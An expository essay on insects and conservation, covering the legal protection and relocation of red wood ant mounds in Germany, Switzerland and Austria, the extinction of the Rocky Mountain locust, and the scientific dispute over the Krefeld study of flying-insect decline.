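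Switzerland has protected red wood ants since 1966, before any other group of insects. The current provision is Article 20(2) of the federal ordinance on nature protection (cited in Kanton Bern's *Geschützte Tierarten*, 1994). Kanton Freiburg lists seven *Formica* species and the amazon ant, *Polyergus rufescens*, as protected, out of 132 ant species in the country. Collecting them or destroying their nests requires official permission.

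In Austria, the nine federal states make conservation law. Ambach, in *Waldökologie*, reports that all nine have strictly protected mound-building wood ants since their first conservation laws. *Die Umsiedlung von Waldameisen* (2010) describes how volunteers in Upper Austria, with a special permit from the district authority, use a home-built suction device to move nests out of private gardens.

### How to move a mound

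A builder in Germany who finds a mound should mark it, keep machinery away and contact the conservation authority. If the builder can't plan around the mound, a trained person has to move it. *Umsiedelung von Waldameisenvölkern* (2011), a short guide from the Deutsche Ameisenschutzwarte, the national ant conservation association, describes how.

Ideally, somebody walks the entire site before construction starts and maps every nest, including those in long grass, where one of the protected species often lives. Markers have to go up before winter, because snow can hide a mound from a digger driver. The builder then applies for a permit under section 45(7) of the Act, which allows exceptions to the bans for purposes that include protecting wildlife. Digging up the nest thus counts as protecting the ants, presumably because the building work would otherwise kill them.

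Nobody can move a colony in winter, when the ants lie torpid deep underground. The best time is from early spring, when they come up to warm themselves in the sun, until about mid-May. During this period the whole colony, queens included, stays in the upper part of the mound. The association considers mid-July the normal limit and warns that moves in late July or August often fail. Near houses it recommends stopping in mid-May, because ants from a disturbed nest may take refuge indoors.

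The new site should be open woodland, not on a north-facing slope, with no other wood ants or carpenter ants and no construction planned there. It must be at least 300 metres from the old one, or the ants may walk back.

The crew digs out the nest by hand, layer by layer, and moves it in barrels. They also cut out any tree stump under the mound, since the queens are often among its roots. At the new site, they rebuild the mound loosely around branches, put bee food inside and pour a ring of sugar around it.

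Some ants always stay behind and start building again, so the crew has to return every five to seven days to collect them.

The association recorded 4,800 relocated colonies in Germany from 1985 to 2010, an average of about 185 a year. Its chart lists 23 causes, including roads, houses, airfields, cemeteries and reservoirs. Each cause accounts for at least eight colonies, so people moved at least eight to make way for reservoirs.

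According to the guide, two in ten colonies leave their new site. This is the closest it comes to a success rate, but the figure is weak evidence because it is a round number from people who carry out relocations, with no explanation of how long anyone watched the nests. It also doesn't measure survival, since a colony that leaves may do well elsewhere and one that stays may die the next winter. The guide gives no costs either.

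### Nineteen nests in Landsberg

*Bebauungsplan Frauenwald V Ameisenumsiedlung 2021* (Königsdorfer, Lober and Bauer, 2021) documents a relocation in unusual detail. The Bavarian town of Landsberg am Lech wanted to clear more woodland for a business park on former military land, and surveyors had found 21 nests of *F. polyctena* there. The regional government issued a permit on 18 June 2021, and the relocation team started digging three days later.

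Two of the nests were empty. The team moved the other 19 to a spruce wood owned by the town, merging two pairs of neighbouring nests and splitting another nest in two, which left 18. Some of the mounds were 1.5 metres high and had grown into tree roots.

The ants left behind made more work for the team by starting 43 new nests on the old site, including six from each of two original mounds. The team's table lists work on 14 days, the last on 17 August. The report gives no costs, but so many visits by trained people must have cost a fair amount.

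Königsdorfer and colleagues concluded that all 21 colonies had moved successfully, although two of the nests had contained no ants. They finished the report on 21 September, two months after moving the last nest. By then the colonies had rebuilt their mounds and were active, but they hadn't yet been through a winter. Even if all 18 later survived the winter, the sample is so small that the true failure rate could still be about 15 percent.

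The town still planned to fell the old wood, and the team advised doing so that winter because ants would otherwise settle there again in the spring. Moving a colony can save its ants, but the region still loses their old habitat. The new site must have no other wood ants, so the relocated colony takes up space that a new colony might eventually have used.

### The Tesla factory and the Berlin flats

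In 2018 Elon Musk explained the danger of AI with an analogy about road builders and ants. In February 2020 his company Tesla began clearing 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, for a car factory. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) reported that Tesla would have to relocate forest ants, and that workers would dig out numerous colonies with "shovels and little diggers". Clean Energy Wire reported that Tesla's published list of environmental measures included resettling the ants. Both reports describe plans, not results. February is too early to move wood ants, so if Tesla followed the usual advice, its crews had to leave the nests in place until spring.

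In Berlin, a single nest held up work on a much larger housing scheme. The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?* reported that the developer, the Groth Group, found the nest in July 2025 on a site where it had already spent a long time moving sand lizards. Berlinboxx, a business magazine, described the nest as hidden under brambles and hops. The conservation authority refused permission to move it because Berlin's relocation season runs only from mid-March to mid-May. In Landsberg, the team had moved three nests after mid-July, so a builder's wait depends partly on the local authority.

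Groth later largely withdrew from the project. The Berliner Senat, the city government, said it didn't know why, and pointed to a joint statement in which Groth and the district said that nature conservation had been part of the planning from the start. The ants didn't stop the scheme, and in June 2026 WÖHR + BAUER's *Start der Ausschreibung zur Erschließung* (2026) announced that tendering had begun for the infrastructure for about 2,700 homes, including some 420 terraced houses by Groth.

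### Why these ants and not others

Switzerland protected wood ants in 1966 because foresters wanted their help against insect pests, as Glanzmann (2018), in *Die wichtigsten Grundsätze im Ameisenschutz*, explains. (Usefulness has won other insects protection too, honeybees above all.)

Wermelinger and colleagues estimate that a nest of a million red wood ants needs about 30 kilograms of insects a year, or nearly ten million prey, along with 500 kilograms of honeydew, the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. In pine plantations that caterpillars had stripped bare, people have repeatedly seen islands of green trees around the mounds.

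Experiments support the idea. In Finland, a researcher put bands of glue around some birch trunks to keep the ants off. Trees that the ants could still climb had half as many autumnal moth caterpillars as the banded trees, and three quarters fewer aphids of one species that the ants eat. A similar study in England had almost the same results.

But wood ants can't be relied on to prevent an outbreak. They work best against caterpillars that develop in spring, when the colony needs the most food, and they protect some aphids from predators in return for honeydew. Each mound also benefits at most about a hectare of the forest around it. Swiss forests below 900 metres have only 0.12 mounds per hectare, so even if none of these areas overlapped, the ants could protect at most 12 percent of the lowland forest.

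Red wood ants are probably protected for other reasons besides their usefulness. A mound the height of a person is easy to find, mark with a stake and fence off, whereas a law protecting ants that nest under stones would be hard to enforce. Wood ants also have a good reputation. Glanzmann calls them busy little forest helpers, and *Die Umsiedlung von Waldameisen* reports that many people watch a small nest in their garden with friendly interest. Unlike the black garden ant, wood ants also have a network of people who look after them. In Bavaria, members of the Ameisenschutzwarte LV Bayern move nests and record their locations, and many county officials have trained as ant keepers.

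Ordinary ants get only the general protection that German law gives all wild animals, which forbids killing them without reasonable cause. Building a factory counts as a reasonable cause, so nobody had to move the ordinary ants in the forest that Tesla cleared. If temperate leaf litter holds half as many ants as tropical litter, Schultheiss and colleagues' figures imply that a forest of that size contains very roughly 60 to 120 million ants.

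People treat some other ants as pests. *Bekämpfung der Tapinoma Magnum* (Bellersheim, 2026) describes a campaign Karlsruhe is organising against an invasive Mediterranean ant, with maps of the infested area, letters to affected households and free advice for gardeners. Germany can therefore pay people to rescue one ant species and kill another, and the difference has little to do with what it is like to be either ant.

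### Whether protection has kept their numbers up

There is little reliable information on how red wood ants have fared under legal protection, and nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Nationalpark Hunsrück-Hochwald (2024) reports that mound-building wood ants have declined in recent decades, but the park had only just begun to record which species it had. In Switzerland, Wermelinger and colleagues found long-standing concern about a decline but hardly any figures. The first systematic national survey, from 2009 to 2017, found 371 mounds on 4.6 percent of 6,357 forest plots, but there is no earlier count to compare it with, so there is no trend yet. The best local figure is still the 43 percent fall in nest mounds that van Buggenum recorded in part of the Netherlands.

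The German Red List entry, Rote-Liste-Zentrum's *Formica exsecta Nylander, 1846*, classifies this protected relative of the red wood ants as endangered, with a moderate long-term decline that has continued recently at an unknown rate.

Relocation is too rare to make much difference to these trends. Germany has about 11 million hectares of forest, which would hold about 1.3 million mounds at the density of lowland Switzerland. The 185 mounds that people moved in an average year would be one in 7,000 of these. Even if mounds were ten times scarcer, the share would be one in 700.

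Much of the damage comes from changes that don't involve digging up a nest. The Red List attributes the decline of *F. exsecta* to excess nutrients in the soil and to scrub and planted trees taking over dry grassland. A landowner who lets a sunny meadow grow over may get rid of the ants as surely as a builder would, but doesn't need a permit to move them.

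## How the Rocky Mountain locust went extinct

The Rocky Mountain locust, *Melanoplus spretus*, was a grasshopper that periodically bred in enormous numbers in the northern Rockies and flew out over the Great Plains, where it ate farmers' crops. In the 1870s there were trillions of them. Nobody has found a living one since the early 1900s. Farmers and governments tried hard to kill the locusts, with little success, but settlers probably wiped them out unintentionally by ploughing and watering their land.

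### The swarm of 1875

The most famous figure for a swarm comes from A. L. Child, a doctor in Plattsmouth, Nebraska, who also kept weather records. His letter appears in the U.S. Entomological Commission's *Second Report of the United States Entomological Commission*, published in 1880. For five days in June 1875, Child watched locusts stream north overhead. He telegraphed to towns east and west and learned that the line was 110 miles wide without a break. The wind averaged about ten miles an hour, and he judged that the locusts were doing at least 15. If they flew day and night, the swarm was

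5 × 24 hours × 15 miles per hour = 1,800 miles long,

and it covered 1,800 × 110 = 198,000 square miles, more than the area of California. Child called this "utterly incredible, yet how can we put it aside?"

The doubtful step in the estimate is the assumption that the locusts flew 24 hours a day. Child could see them for only six or seven hours a day, and he inferred that they kept going all night because he never saw such masses come down in the evening. If they flew only while he could see them, the estimated area drops to between 50,000 and 58,000 square miles.

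The swarm put at 198,000 square miles was probably made up of locusts that had hatched in the states to the south and were taking off day after day as they got their wings. It can't have covered that whole area at one moment, because a column 1,800 miles long and heading north would have stretched back to southern Mexico when its front reached Plattsmouth, and the Commission did not think the species lived in Mexico.

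Nobody counted the locusts, and estimates of their number vary widely. The usual figure for the 198,000-square-mile swarm is 12.5 trillion, or 24 locusts for every square metre of ground beneath it. Jeffrey Lockwood, an entomologist at the University of Wyoming, put the number at only 10 billion in an essay for High Country News (2003). That would be one locust to every 50 square metres, too few to dim the sun much. A Times Higher Education review of Lockwood's later book gives about 15 trillion for the swarms at their height. They would have weighed 8.5 million tons, compared with 11 million tons for the bison on the plains.

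### The war on the locust

The locusts did about $200 million worth of damage to crops between 1873 and 1877, and the army handed out food, blankets and clothing to ruined families. In 1877 Nebraska passed a law requiring people aged 16 to 60 to spend at least two days killing locusts at hatching time or pay a $10 fine. Missouri offered a bounty of $1 a bushel in March, falling to 10 cents by June. (A bushel of new hatchlings contains far more locusts than a bushel of nearly grown ones.)

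Farmers dug ditches, lit fires and dragged "grasshopper dozers", metal pans coated with coal tar or molasses, through their fields. Each dozer could catch up to 20 bushels a day, according to the McCook Gazette's *Grasshopper invasion*. At a rough guess of 35,000 grown locusts per bushel, that was 700,000 a day. Ten thousand dozers would have needed almost five years to catch 12.5 trillion locusts, even if none bred in the meantime.

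Some of these methods saved crops. In central Montana in 1878, farmers burned straw and manure in the path of wingless young locusts and floated coal oil on their irrigation ditches, and they lost less than a quarter of what they had sown. But these methods did little against locusts that hatched where nobody farmed.

The Commission, which Congress funded to find a remedy, considered burning the grass across the breeding grounds each spring, after the eggs hatched. The authorities in north-western Iowa had already tried this carefully, but just as many locusts came to eat the wheat afterwards. The Commission also helped to import two dozen English rooks to eat locusts in Colorado. Some died on the voyage, and nearly all the others died soon after landing. As with fire ants a century later, deliberately killing the insects over so large an area looked hopeless, and the Commission wrote that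 it saw no prospect of exterminating them.

### The last specimens

The locusts became scarce after 1877, as they had after earlier outbreaks. In 1879 the settled parts of Montana had none. The territorial auditor expected them back the following year, and a newspaper editor in Missoula thought western Montana was safe until 1885, but swarms on the scale of the 1870s never returned.

Norman Criddle, a naturalist, caught a male and a female Rocky Mountain locust in Manitoba in July 1902, and most entomologists regard these as the last living specimens. Recently Extinct Species' *Melanoplus spretus Walsh, 1866* also gives 1902 as the date of the last record, but there is a record of three from Colorado in August 1904. The IUCN listed the species as extinct in 2014.

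### Back to the valleys

In 1990 Lockwood and his colleague Larry DeBrey published the explanation that is now most widely accepted. They argued that the locust was abundant only during outbreaks and otherwise lived in a few river valleys in Montana, Wyoming and nearby parts of the Rockies.

Locusts are grasshoppers that change when crowded. Chemical signals from their droppings and repeated brushing against the hairs on their hind legs cause them to grow longer wings, gather into bands and eventually fly off. Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust could lay eggs as far as Texas, but on the lower, damper plains their descendants died out within a few generations. The species therefore depended on the locusts that stayed in, or returned to, its permanent home.

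When an outbreak collapsed, the survivors were mostly in grassy valley bottoms. Settlers wanted this land because it was flat and fertile and had water. They ploughed it, flooded it for irrigation and grazed cattle and sheep on it. They also removed the beavers, whose dams had controlled the flow of the streams. Locust eggs spent the autumn and winter in the top few centimetres of soil, where a plough could bury them or turn them up to dry, and the young couldn't fly for weeks after hatching. In the terms used for ant colonies, farming raised the death rate *d* in nearly every refuge at once, when there were no swarms elsewhere to replace the losses.

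Lockwood said in High Country News that the idea came to him while preparing a class on the monarch butterfly. Monarchs spread across much of North America in summer, but the eastern population winters in a few patches of Mexican forest, which loggers could clear in weeks.

### How small the refuges were

In 1874 locusts did damage across an estimated 2 million square miles. The Commission put the permanent region, where the species could sustain itself, at 500,000 square miles in one chapter and 400,000 in another. It thought eggs probably never covered more than 25,000 or 30,000 square miles of that region except in the biggest outbreaks. Lockwood and DeBrey's estimates for the refuges range from 3 to 3,000 square miles.

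| | Square miles | Share of the area damaged in 1874 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damaged in 1874 | 2,000,000 | 100% |
| Permanent region | 400,000 to 500,000 | 20 to 25% |
| Ground with eggs, outside the biggest outbreaks | up to 30,000 | up to 1.5% |
| Refuge valleys | 3 to 3,000 | 0.00015 to 0.15% |

Three thousand square miles would hold 12,000 homesteads of 160 acres, the standard size of a free government land grant at the time. The whole area damaged in 1874 would hold 8 million. According to the census, Montana's population rose from about 39,000 in 1880 to 243,000 in 1900. That was enough people to transform most of the good valley land there, but far too few to transform the plains.

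The locust's habitat could be narrow. An army lieutenant in Wyoming reported in a letter that in July 1879 he found immense numbers of locusts along Cedar Creek, on a strip of grass that reached no more than 150 yards from either bank. None of them went into the sagebrush beyond. A strip 300 yards wide has about a sixth of a square mile of grass per mile of creek, so a single homestead laid out along the water could have covered the grass along a mile and a half of the creek.

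### What supports the explanation

Some of the best evidence dates from before the extinction. Riley's *The Locust Plague in the United States* (1877) mapped a region where the locust bred permanently and from which the disastrous swarms came. The Commission, which Riley headed, later mapped the vegetation and probable breeding grounds in more detail. It described the breeding grounds as limited areas in the richer valleys and plateaus and strips along watercourses. Another commissioner, A. S. Packard, pointed out that settlers would eventually take these lands for farming and grazing. He predicted that within ten or twenty years the locusts might be "in many places locally exterminated".

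Lockwood and his students also spent years searching glaciers for locusts that had frozen to death on the ice. The insects had rotted at one glacier in Montana and were only a few years old at another. The team then found 130 largely intact Rocky Mountain locusts on Knife Point Glacier in Wyoming. Wind had probably carried their swarm into the mountains in the early 1600s. The ice layers also contained traces of other outbreaks over several centuries.

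The species had therefore boomed and crashed many times before there was a farm in the region. The crash after 1877 was not unusual in itself, but the locusts never recovered from it. The evidence from the glaciers doesn't explain why, and Lockwood admitted that it had revealed "frustratingly little" about the species' death.

Nobody surveyed the locusts when their numbers were lowest, so Lockwood and DeBrey had to infer how far the species' range shrank. This is the weak point in their explanation, because the Commission's breeding grounds included large stretches of short-grass plains in Montana and Canada as well as valleys. Criddle's specimens also fit the explanation a little awkwardly, because they came from Manitoba, which is prairie hundreds of miles from the Rockies. They may have been stragglers. Criddle also lived in Manitoba, and there were few entomologists in the mountain valleys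 to catch a later specimen.

Another difficulty with the farming explanation is that the locust should have survived in valleys that were never farmed. In the 1990s Lockwood's team searched meadows along the Yellowstone River where nobody had farmed or grazed cattle, and found no Rocky Mountain locusts.

Lockwood returned to the question in *The fate of the Rocky Mountain locust, Melanoplus spretus Walsh* (2010), which considers changes in the forests and the role of metapopulations. A metapopulation is a set of local populations that occasionally die out and get replaced by migrants from the others. Let *h* be the share of valleys still fit for locusts, *e* the rate at which local populations die out, and *c* the rate at which each occupied valley sends out successful colonists. In the simplest model, the share of valleys with locusts settles at

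*h* − *e*/*c*.

Suppose that the local extinction rate, *e*, is 0.1 a year and the colonization rate, *c*, is 0.2. With every valley intact, locusts live in half of them. Once settlers have taken half the valleys, the locusts eventually disappear from the untouched ones too. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the model shows how a species can die out while good habitat remains.

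### Bison, fire, climate and crops

Before 1990, entomologists tended to blame the extinction on several large changes. One was the loss of the bison, whose grazing and trampling had kept much of the prairie short. The timing fits fairly well, since hunters had killed nearly all the northern herds by the mid-1880s. But ranchers soon put cattle on the same grass, and it isn't clear why the locusts would have needed bison in particular.

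The end of the fires that Native Americans used to set might have mattered in a similar way, by letting the grass grow too thick for the locusts to lay eggs. Fire itself seems to have had little direct effect on them. The Commission reported that burning grass didn't kill the eggs, and that many of the young escaped on bare patches the flames missed. In May 1879 a man in Nebraska saw plenty of young locusts on prairie that had burned at most two days earlier.

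Climate is a stronger alternative explanation for the extinction. *An analysis of the contrasting fates of locust swarms on the plains* (2013) compares North America with eastern China, where locusts continued to swarm after 1880. It attributes the difference to how often certain combinations of temperature and rainfall occurred in each region. It also gives a good reason to doubt that early pesticides were responsible, since Chinese farmers used far more effective ones in the 1950s and swarms still came back in the 1960s.

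The climate comparison could explain why outbreaks stopped in North America, but it doesn't explain why the last scattered locusts died too. Archaeologists have found a store of the insects in Nevada that is about 14,000 years old, so the species had already survived the end of the last ice age. Climate and farming may also have worked together, because a run of poor years would have kept the locusts in the valleys for longer when the valleys were filling with farms.

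The effect of new crops on the locust is hard to separate from the effects of other farming practices. Young grasshoppers of several species grow poorly on alfalfa, which settlers planted widely in irrigated valleys. But the Rocky Mountain locust ate at least 50 kinds of plant, and farmers also ploughed and flooded the alfalfa fields. Farmers on the plains switched to winter wheat, which ripened before the swarms arrived. This protected the harvest but did the locusts little harm.

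### Whether it was a separate species

For a long time some entomologists suspected that the Rocky Mountain locust was only the swarming form of a grasshopper that still exists, most likely *Melanoplus sanguinipes*, a common farm pest. If they were right, the species never went extinct and only stopped swarming. The two look very much alike, and specimens are still misidentified. A batch from North Dakota that seemed to be Rocky Mountain locusts turned out to be the migratory form of a related grasshopper.

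Chapco and Litzenberger (2004), in *A DNA investigation into the mysterious disappearance of the Rocky Mountain grasshopper*, used mitochondrial DNA to test whether the locust was a form of *M. sanguinipes*. They obtained the DNA from museum specimens and from locusts that had spent 400 years in a glacier, and the two sets matched. If the locust had been a form of *M. sanguinipes*, its DNA should have fallen among that species' own variants, but its closest relative appeared to be another grasshopper, *M. bruneri*.

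This counts against the swarming-form idea but doesn't rule it out. The mitochondrial DNA didn't separate several of the living species into distinct groups either, probably because they diverged too recently. The entry *Melanoplus spretus (Walsh, 1866)* in the Orthoptera Species File, the standard catalogue of grasshoppers and their relatives, lists the locust as a valid, extinct species in the *sanguinipes* group.

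The museum specimens were also genetically varied, with no sign of a severe bottleneck before the species died out. This is compatible with the refuge explanation, because even a small refuge can hold enough locusts to preserve variation. At one locust per square metre, three square miles would hold nearly 8 million. Specimens from the swarms of the 1870s also can't show what happened to the species in the 1880s.

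Whole genomes could show whether the locust was already declining before the settlers came, but nobody appears to have published one. In 2025, the 2004 sequences were still the only ones for the species in the main public database. *Whole genomes from the extinct Xerces Blue butterfly* (2024), which describes itself as the first such study of any extinct insect, used museum specimens to show that this Californian butterfly had been declining for tens of thousands of years before people built over its habitat. Until the locust is studied in the same way, some biologists will continue to regard the cause of its extinction as unsettled. A 2020 genetic study of the Moroccan locust, *Insights into the neutral and adaptive processes shaping the spatial distribution*, still called the extinction inexplicable.

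### Fifteen trillion locusts

At its height, the Rocky Mountain locust was far more numerous than most ant species are. Dividing 20 quadrillion ants by 14,000 species gives an average of 1.4 trillion per species, and there were about ten times that many locusts. The typical ant species must have far fewer than the average, because a few very common species raise it.

The locusts' numbers protected them from hopperdozers and bounties only in years when the population was large. At one locust per square metre, refuges totalling 3,000 square miles would have held about 8 billion, or one for every 2,000 at the peak. The species' safety depended on how many locusts survived the bad years and how many separate places they lived in during them. An ant species that nests in woods and fields from Spain to Poland is much less likely to go extinct, even if its population never comes near the locust's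 peak of 15 trillion.

Lockwood called the extinction "a complete accident", but the Commission had recommended settling the breeding grounds as the best way to keep the locusts down, and had put encouraging settlement first on its list of things the government could do. Still, it hoped only to reduce their numbers, and few settlers can have moved to Montana to fight locusts. They came for land, and would have ploughed the valleys whether or not they hated locusts.

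Grasshoppers as a group survived with little trouble, and *M. sanguinipes* still eats crops across the same plains. The Eskimo curlew, a shorebird that fed on the locusts during its spring migration, is now critically endangered or extinct, though hunters had already killed great numbers of the birds.

While searching the Yellowstone meadows, Lockwood suspected that if the team found survivors, officials might want them destroyed, since the US Endangered Species Act allows an exception for insect pests. His 2010 paper weighs the benefits and drawbacks of bringing the locust back, or putting a similar species in its place, and concludes that it would be worthwhile only under a narrow set of conditions.

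## The Krefeld study and the dispute over insect decline

Farmers noticed when the Rocky Mountain locust stopped coming, but few people monitor most other insects, so their numbers can fall a long way before anyone finds out. In 2017, a society of mostly amateur entomologists in Krefeld, in western Germany, and a group of university ecologists reported a very large fall in the number of insects in German nature reserves. Newspapers soon wrote about an "insect apocalypse". Researchers have argued since then about how large the decline is, what caused it and how much of the world it affects.

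### Twenty-seven years of traps

The Entomological Society Krefeld catches insects in Malaise traps, which look like small open-sided tents. An insect that flies into the central wall of netting tends to climb towards the light and into a bottle of alcohol at the top. The traps run day and night and mainly catch insects flying within a metre of the ground.

*More than 75 percent decline over 27 years in total flying insect biomass* (Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,503 catches that the society had made in 63 protected areas between 1989 and 2016. Fifty-seven of the areas were in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Krefeld. The society used traps of identical design and always weighed the catch in the same way. Its members poured each bottle onto a sieve, waited until the alcohol dripped only once every ten seconds, and weighed the wet insects. Repeating the procedure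 on the same samples gave results that differed by 0.4 percent on average. The catches weighed 53.5 kilograms in total and probably contained millions of insects.

Weighing the catch meant that nobody had to count or identify every insect, but a lighter catch could mean fewer insects, smaller insects or both.

Hallmann and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the daily catch depended on the time of year, the type of habitat, the particular site and the year. The model estimated that the catch shrank by 6.1 percent a year. Over 27 years, that leaves

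0.939²⁷ ≈ 0.18

of the original catch, a fall of 82 percent. This is the figure for midsummer, when the traps catch most. The fall was smaller in spring and autumn, and for the whole season from April to October it came to 76 percent.

### Most sites had traps in only one year

The main criticism of the study is that the society rarely went back to the same place. It trapped at 37 of the 63 sites in only one year, at 20 sites in two years, at five sites in three years and at one site in four years. It moved the traps partly because trapping at one spot year after year could deplete the insects. In 21 of the 25 years with data, it had traps at four sites or fewer.

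The 76 percent figure therefore comes mostly from comparing some places in earlier years with other places in later ones, not from averaging declines observed at each of the 63 sites. If the society had happened to sample insect-rich sites first and poorer ones later, its catches would have fallen even if insect numbers had stayed the same at every site.

Hallmann and colleagues answered this by rerunning the model on only the 26 sites with traps in more than one year. The decline was 76.2 percent, almost the same as before.

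Their other results also make it unlikely that the choice of sites explains the decline. Traps in nutrient-rich grassland and wasteland caught 43 percent more than traps in heaths and dunes, so a complete switch from the first kind of habitat to the second would have reduced the catch by only 30 percent. Sites within a habitat differed too. In the study's final model, a site one standard deviation above the average caught about 40 percent more than an average site. For these differences alone to produce a fall of three quarters, the early sites would have had to be more than four standard deviations better than the late ones. (This estimate comes from the same sparse data, so it isn't fully independent of the criticism.)

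The timing of the repeat visits is harder to dismiss. Of the society's 33 return visits to sites it had already sampled, 27 were in 2014, 2015 or 2016, including 19 in 2014. The check on 26 sites therefore largely compares various earlier years with 2014. If 2014 was a poor year for insects, the check would exaggerate the decline just as the full data would.

The decline may also look different in other traps. Hallmann and colleagues pointed to a British study that used 12-metre-tall suction traps at four sites from 1973 to 2002 and found a fall in biomass at only one. Tall traps catch high-flying insects, and most of the British catch belonged to a single family of flies, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they do show that different traps can sample quite different groups of "flying insects".

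### Why the traps reveal little about ants

The only ants that fly into a Malaise trap are young queens and males on mating flights, though a few wingless workers may walk up the netting. In a colony with 10,000 workers and 200 young queens, 98 percent of the females never fly.

If the number of winged ants in a trap fell by half, half the nearby colonies might have died, but the colonies might also have raised fewer queens that year, or the wind might have been blowing the other way on the one afternoon when they flew. The total weight of the catch is even less informative about ants. If ants made up 1 percent of it, the loss of every ant in the reserve would lower the total by 1 percent, which is too little to notice.

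Ants could still suffer from a shortage of other insects, because many ants eat insects. The 53.5 kilograms of insects that the society collected in 27 years would feed one large red wood ant nest for less than two years. But a decline in ants' food is only a reason to look for a decline in ants. Researchers who have looked for one, in Denmark and the Netherlands for example, had to use other methods.

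The total weight of flying insects in a trap seems to be a reasonable guide to their diversity. *Effects of land cover and protected areas on flying insect diversity* describes a network of 75 Malaise traps across Germany. DNA tests distinguished 31,846 species in the catches, and lighter catches generally contained fewer species.

### The claim that 40 percent of species face extinction

In a 2019 review of long-term insect surveys, Francisco Sánchez-Bayo and Kris Wyckhuys suggested that 40 percent of the world's insect species could go extinct within decades. This is a much stronger claim than the Krefeld study's, because a reserve can lose three quarters of its insects by weight without losing a single species.

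In *Worldwide insect declines*, Simmons, Balmford and colleagues (2019) objected first to how the reviewers had searched for surveys, which was to require that papers contain a word beginning with "declin". Papers that report a decline are more likely to contain such a word than papers that report stable or growing numbers. Simmons and colleagues gave an example from Germany, where one team published two studies in the same year. The review included the study that found a decline in leafhoppers and planthoppers but left out the one that found an increase in another group of bugs.

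Suppose there are 200 surveys, half of which find a decline. If the search word appears in 80 percent of the surveys that found a decline and 20 percent of the others, the search returns 80 surveys with declines and 20 without. A reviewer would conclude that insects are declining in 80 percent of places, when the true share is 50 percent.

Simmons and colleagues found a separate problem with the 40 percent figure. The reviewers had used the Red List rules to classify species as threatened, but they counted local and national losses as global and ignored the requirement that a decline be rapid and recent. An insect that disappeared from 80 percent of one country over a century might be in no danger elsewhere.

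Simmons and colleagues agreed that many insects were declining. They thought the review was a useful account of declines in Europe and North America but should not be used as evidence of worldwide trends. The review was still very influential. *Global insect decline is the result of wilful political failure*, which describes the worldwide decline as real, says that media coverage of the review arguably made the public aware of the decline.

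### Down on land, up in fresh water

A fairer search would look for surveys of insects over time, whatever trend they showed. *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* (van Klink, Bowler and colleagues, 2020) combined 166 surveys, including the Krefeld data, that each ran for at least ten years and together covered 1,676 sites in 41 countries.

On average, land insects declined by 0.92 percent a year, or about 9 percent a decade. Insects that live in fresh water for at least part of their lives increased by 1.08 percent a year, or about 11 percent a decade. The land decline is still serious, but it is far slower than the one in the German reserves, where the weight of insects caught in the Krefeld traps fell by 76 percent in 27 years. At 0.92 percent a year, land insects would decline by 22 percent in 27 years and by half in 75 years.

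Trends also varied widely around the average, with steep declines at some sites and increases at others nearby. Much of the overall decline came from North America. Without the North American data, the rate was only 0.49 percent a year, and the evidence for any decline was weak. Leaving out 14 surveys with extreme results reduced the land decline to 0.66 percent a year and the freshwater increase to 0.34 percent. Outside Europe and North America, there was too little data to establish a trend.

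Van Klink and colleagues acknowledged that their sites were not typical of the world's land. Protected areas made up 34 percent of the sites but 15 percent of the land surface, and there were too few sites in cities and intensively farmed areas. Declines were weaker in protected areas, so including so many of them may have made the average look better than it should.

Other researchers criticized the freshwater result in particular. Desquilbet and nine co-authors (2020), one of whom had also worked on the Krefeld study, reviewed all 166 surveys and called the evidence for an increase in freshwater insects "seriously flawed". *Revisiting global trends in freshwater insect biodiversity* raises concerns about relying on total abundance and biomass. A stream can gain insects and still be in worse condition, for example if midges that tolerate dirty water replace mayflies that don't.

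The dispute then moved to the database behind the analysis. Gaume and Desquilbet (2024), in *InsectChange*, concluded that the database in its current state couldn't show worldwide insect trends or their causes. In a statement to the website Retraction Watch, Gaume and Desquilbet (2026) said that about half of the datasets came from studies of particular disturbances or experiments, which were often not natural. Such studies can be good for their original purpose. But if a survey begins just after somebody has dug a pond, the number of water insects will go up, and that increase is little evidence of what is happening in ponds in general.

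This criticism is a convincing objection to a worldwide average. It doesn't imply that land insects are stable, because disturbances can raise or lower insect numbers. Later freshwater studies have had mixed results. According to *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss*, a larger analysis of European streams confirmed the increase there, but an analysis of US streams found strong declines in abundance alongside a rise in the number of species.

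### Whether the weather explains the German decline

In the spring of 2022 the ecologist Jörg Müller noticed a surprising number of insects in forests and meadows, and his team set traps to check. According to the University of Würzburg's *Important Additional Driver of Insect Decline Identified* (2023), the average catch was almost as large as the maximum values in the Krefeld data, and the largest catch, from the university's forest, exceeded all of them.

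Hallmann and colleagues tested whether weather explained the decline and concluded that it didn't. They looked at temperature, rain and wind while the traps were out, and at frost and rainfall the winter before. *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (Müller, Hothorn and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the Krefeld catches and also covered unusual weather at each stage of an insect's life, from egg to adult. For instance, a warm, dry winter can kill insects before they emerge, and a cold, wet spring can stop eggs from hatching.

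In the new model, weather alone accounted for the decline, and no significant trend over the years remained once weather was included. The weather had mostly been bad for insects from 2005 onwards, but it was good in 2022 and the summer before.

That result is weaker than it sounds. If winters gradually warmed while something else was killing insects, warm winters would coincide with small catches, and a model could make the winters look responsible even if they were harmless. The more weather variables researchers can choose from, the more likely they are to find some that follow the decline by chance. A better test is whether the model predicts catches that weren't used to build it. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on newer catches, including those of 2022, so the dispute shifted to whether the newer traps were comparable with the old ones.

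Members of the Krefeld team and others published a reply in *Nature* in March 2025. Radboud University's *Nijmegen Ecologists Refute Insect Study in Nature* reported that the group considered the statistical models misleading and had new data showing no recovery. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Weather not the sole cause of ongoing insect decline* added that Müller's team had sampled artificially created forest niches, which naturally have more insects than other habitats. A large catch there can't show that insects have recovered in the grasslands and heaths where the Krefeld society put its traps.

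*No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade* (Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against a recovery up to 2021. The study used the Krefeld society's methods in 21 reserves across Germany in 2020 and 2021, and catches were as low as in the Krefeld data for 2007 to 2016. This evidence is independent of the 2017 data, although two members of the society took part. The traps were gone by 2022, so the study can't show whether that year was exceptional.

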